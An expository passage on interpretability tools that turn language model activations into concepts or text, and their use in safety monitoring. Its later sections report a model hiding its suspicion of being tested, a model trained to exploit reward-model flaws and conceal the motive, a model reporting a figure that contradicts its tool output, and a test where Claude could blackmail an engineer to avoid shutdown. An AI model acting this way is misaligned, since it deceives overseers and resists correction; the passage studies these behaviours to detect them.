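All of these tests measure how predictive features are after the features have been found. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) made prediction part of the training in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. Their system, from the research organization Transluce, answers questions about a language model using a short list of concepts drawn from the model's activations. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B.

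The system has two parts. The encoder reads the activation $x$ of each token at layer 15, calculates a strength for each of 32,768 concepts, and keeps the 16 strongest. It then turns those 16 back into a vector:

$$x' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of added weights. It receives $x'$ in place of ordinary words, together with a question in plain English. It doesn't receive the original activations, so it can only get information about them through the 16 concepts. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to pick concepts that are useful for many questions.

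Training has two stages:

1. **Predicting text.** Huang and colleagues cut passages of web text into three pieces of 16 tokens. Llama reads the first two pieces, and the encoder compresses its activations on the middle one. From these concepts, the decoder has to predict the third piece. The encoder and decoder learn together, and no one has to label anything.
2. **Answering questions.** The encoder stays fixed while the decoder learns to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the person is married. Huang and colleagues used only conversations in which Llama's answers to several questions revealed a consistent assumption.

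The first stage trains on web text, so the decoder learns to predict what a person wrote rather than what Llama would have written. Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match Llama's predictions, but this worked slightly less well. The system therefore learns about Llama's behavior more directly in the second stage, after the concepts are fixed.

Huang and colleagues scored the concepts' labels by simulation and compared them with features from SAEs trained on the same text. The predictive concepts had higher label scores with fewer than 36 million tokens of training data. With more data, their scores leveled off, and SAEs with 50 active features per token overtook them. Allowing the predictive system more than 16 active concepts did not help.

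The order reversed when Huang and colleagues tested the decoder on Llama's assumptions about users' age and gender, two topics they had left out of the second stage. They built another version of the system around their best SAE, keeping the SAE's weights fixed while they trained the decoder in both stages. This version answered poorly, while the jointly trained version, with enough training, did about as well as LatentQA, a similar system that reads the full activations without a bottleneck. The SAE's features had better labels but were less useful for predicting these assumptions.

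The reason isn't certain. SAE training rewards features for reconstructing the activation, so the strongest ones may describe parts of it that matter little for these questions. The SAE's features may also have contained the right information in a form that was hard for the decoder to use, because the SAE, unlike the jointly trained encoder, didn't learn to make its concepts readable to the decoder. Training a simple probe on the SAE's features for the same questions would help separate these explanations.

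Better prediction doesn't reliably lead to better labels, either. Huang and colleagues trained other SAEs to preserve Llama's next-token probabilities instead of its activations, and these SAEs' label scores leveled off in the same way.

A concept can be useful even if its label is misleading. In one test question, Llama's system prompt described the user as having "male-pattern genetic predispositions", and the user asked about hormonal imbalances. Two of the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", neither of which appeared in the conversation. Because both are men's names, the decoder could use the concepts as evidence that Llama assumed the user was male. Someone who read only the labels might have dismissed the concepts as noise.

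The labels can also point to explanations that don't appear in the model's output. When Llama refuses a harmful request, its response usually mentions the user's safety. The decoder's explanation mentions legal liability instead, and concepts with labels about liability are active. Huang and colleagues suggest that liability is a hidden influence on the refusals. The active concepts are consistent with that, but removing them and checking whether Llama still refuses would be a much better test.

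### Text that can rebuild an activation

A concept list limits what a description can express. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a method that describes an activation in ordinary paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer $V$, turns an activation into a few hundred tokens of text. The other, the reconstructor $R$, reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which they report as

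$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - R(V(x))\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$. The finished systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This is the goal of an SAE with text in place of features, and it has a similar weakness, since a high score doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a code that only they can decode, and in some early runs the text became garbled as the scores rose. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on readable summaries, which Claude Opus 4.5 writes by imagining what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. The summaries keep the text readable, but they may also teach the verbalizer to produce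 plausible guesses.

The final systems don't seem to rely on a code. Paraphrasing the text, reordering its points or translating it into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew what information an activation should contain, and the descriptions generally recovered more of it as training progressed. Some gains were small, such as an increase from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions. But the descriptions contained many false claims about the text the model was reading, and the rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. So the reconstruction score can improve without a drop in the rate of false claims.

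Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description might correctly identify the topic but name a source that the passage never mentions. Claims that reappeared at several nearby tokens were also more reliable than ones that appeared once. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to determine whether any particular claim was true.

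### Testing a description by changing it

False claims about the text are easy to catch by reading the text. Claims about what the model is planning or believes are harder to check, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the reconstructor to test some of them causally. They edited a description, rebuilt activations from the original and edited versions, and steered the model with the difference, $\Delta$:

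$$x' = x + \alpha\,\|x\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}, \qquad \Delta = R(\text{edited}) - R(\text{original})$$

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The description at the end of that line suggested the model already planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed rabbits to mice throughout the description and also replaced related words such as "carrots" and "habit". When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending with "rabbit" and often ended with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

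The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely. In another test that avoids this problem, a system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often, and the edit had a larger effect than a random direction did. Neither word names a number, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. The behavior was fragile, though, and didn't appear on Anthropic's public service.

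A description can also lead to a prediction about something outside the model, such as its training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that, from early on, the model treated Russian as the user's real first language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore guessed that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and they later found such examples.

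### Detecting suspicions that a model doesn't mention

The main safety use so far is to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and it may not write down its suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a research summary for general readers, reports signs of suspicion in 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

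Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript as suspicious if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens had a description that mentioned a test. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so they checked whether the percentage of suspicious transcripts changed when the model's belief that it was being tested should have changed. They compared tests with real use, rewrote test questions to sound more natural, and steered the model toward or away from awareness of being tested. The percentage generally moved in the expected direction, even on tests where the model never mentioned its suspicion. This supports comparisons between tests, but not the percentages themselves, because checking more tokens would probably raise them.

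These checks also don't show whether a suspicious model acts differently. To validate the measurement as a forecast of behavior, researchers would have to show that it predicts which answers change when the same request seems real.

An auditing experiment is closer to a practical test. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it did so. An AI agent then had to discover this motive. The agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had natural language autoencoders but no access to the training data. Without the autoencoders, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE in this experiment had features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive behind them.

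The autoencoder's advantage depended on which training data the agent could search and which layer the autoencoder was trained on. When the agent could search the part of the data that described the flaws, searching worked well by itself and the autoencoder added nothing. An autoencoder trained on a later layer described individual quirks but not the motive.

### From investigation to monitoring

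An auditor can follow up a doubtful description with other tests. In one investigation, Opus 4.6 reported 491 for a calculation although its code tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced the answer through SAE features and found the same explanation. A monitor that must raise an alarm during a conversation has much less time for such checks.

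Anthropic is nevertheless moving in this direction. In a December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that his team long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now favors work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they solve problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

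Some of Anthropic's production monitors now rely on tools that turn activations into text, though according to Lindsey these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A natural language autoencoder also writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript.

Checking only some of the tokens can miss even an obvious warning. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the descriptions indicated suspicion of a test less often than Claude's own writing did. The 50 sampled tokens usually didn't include any from the short passage where Claude stated its suspicion, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to that passage didn't mention it.
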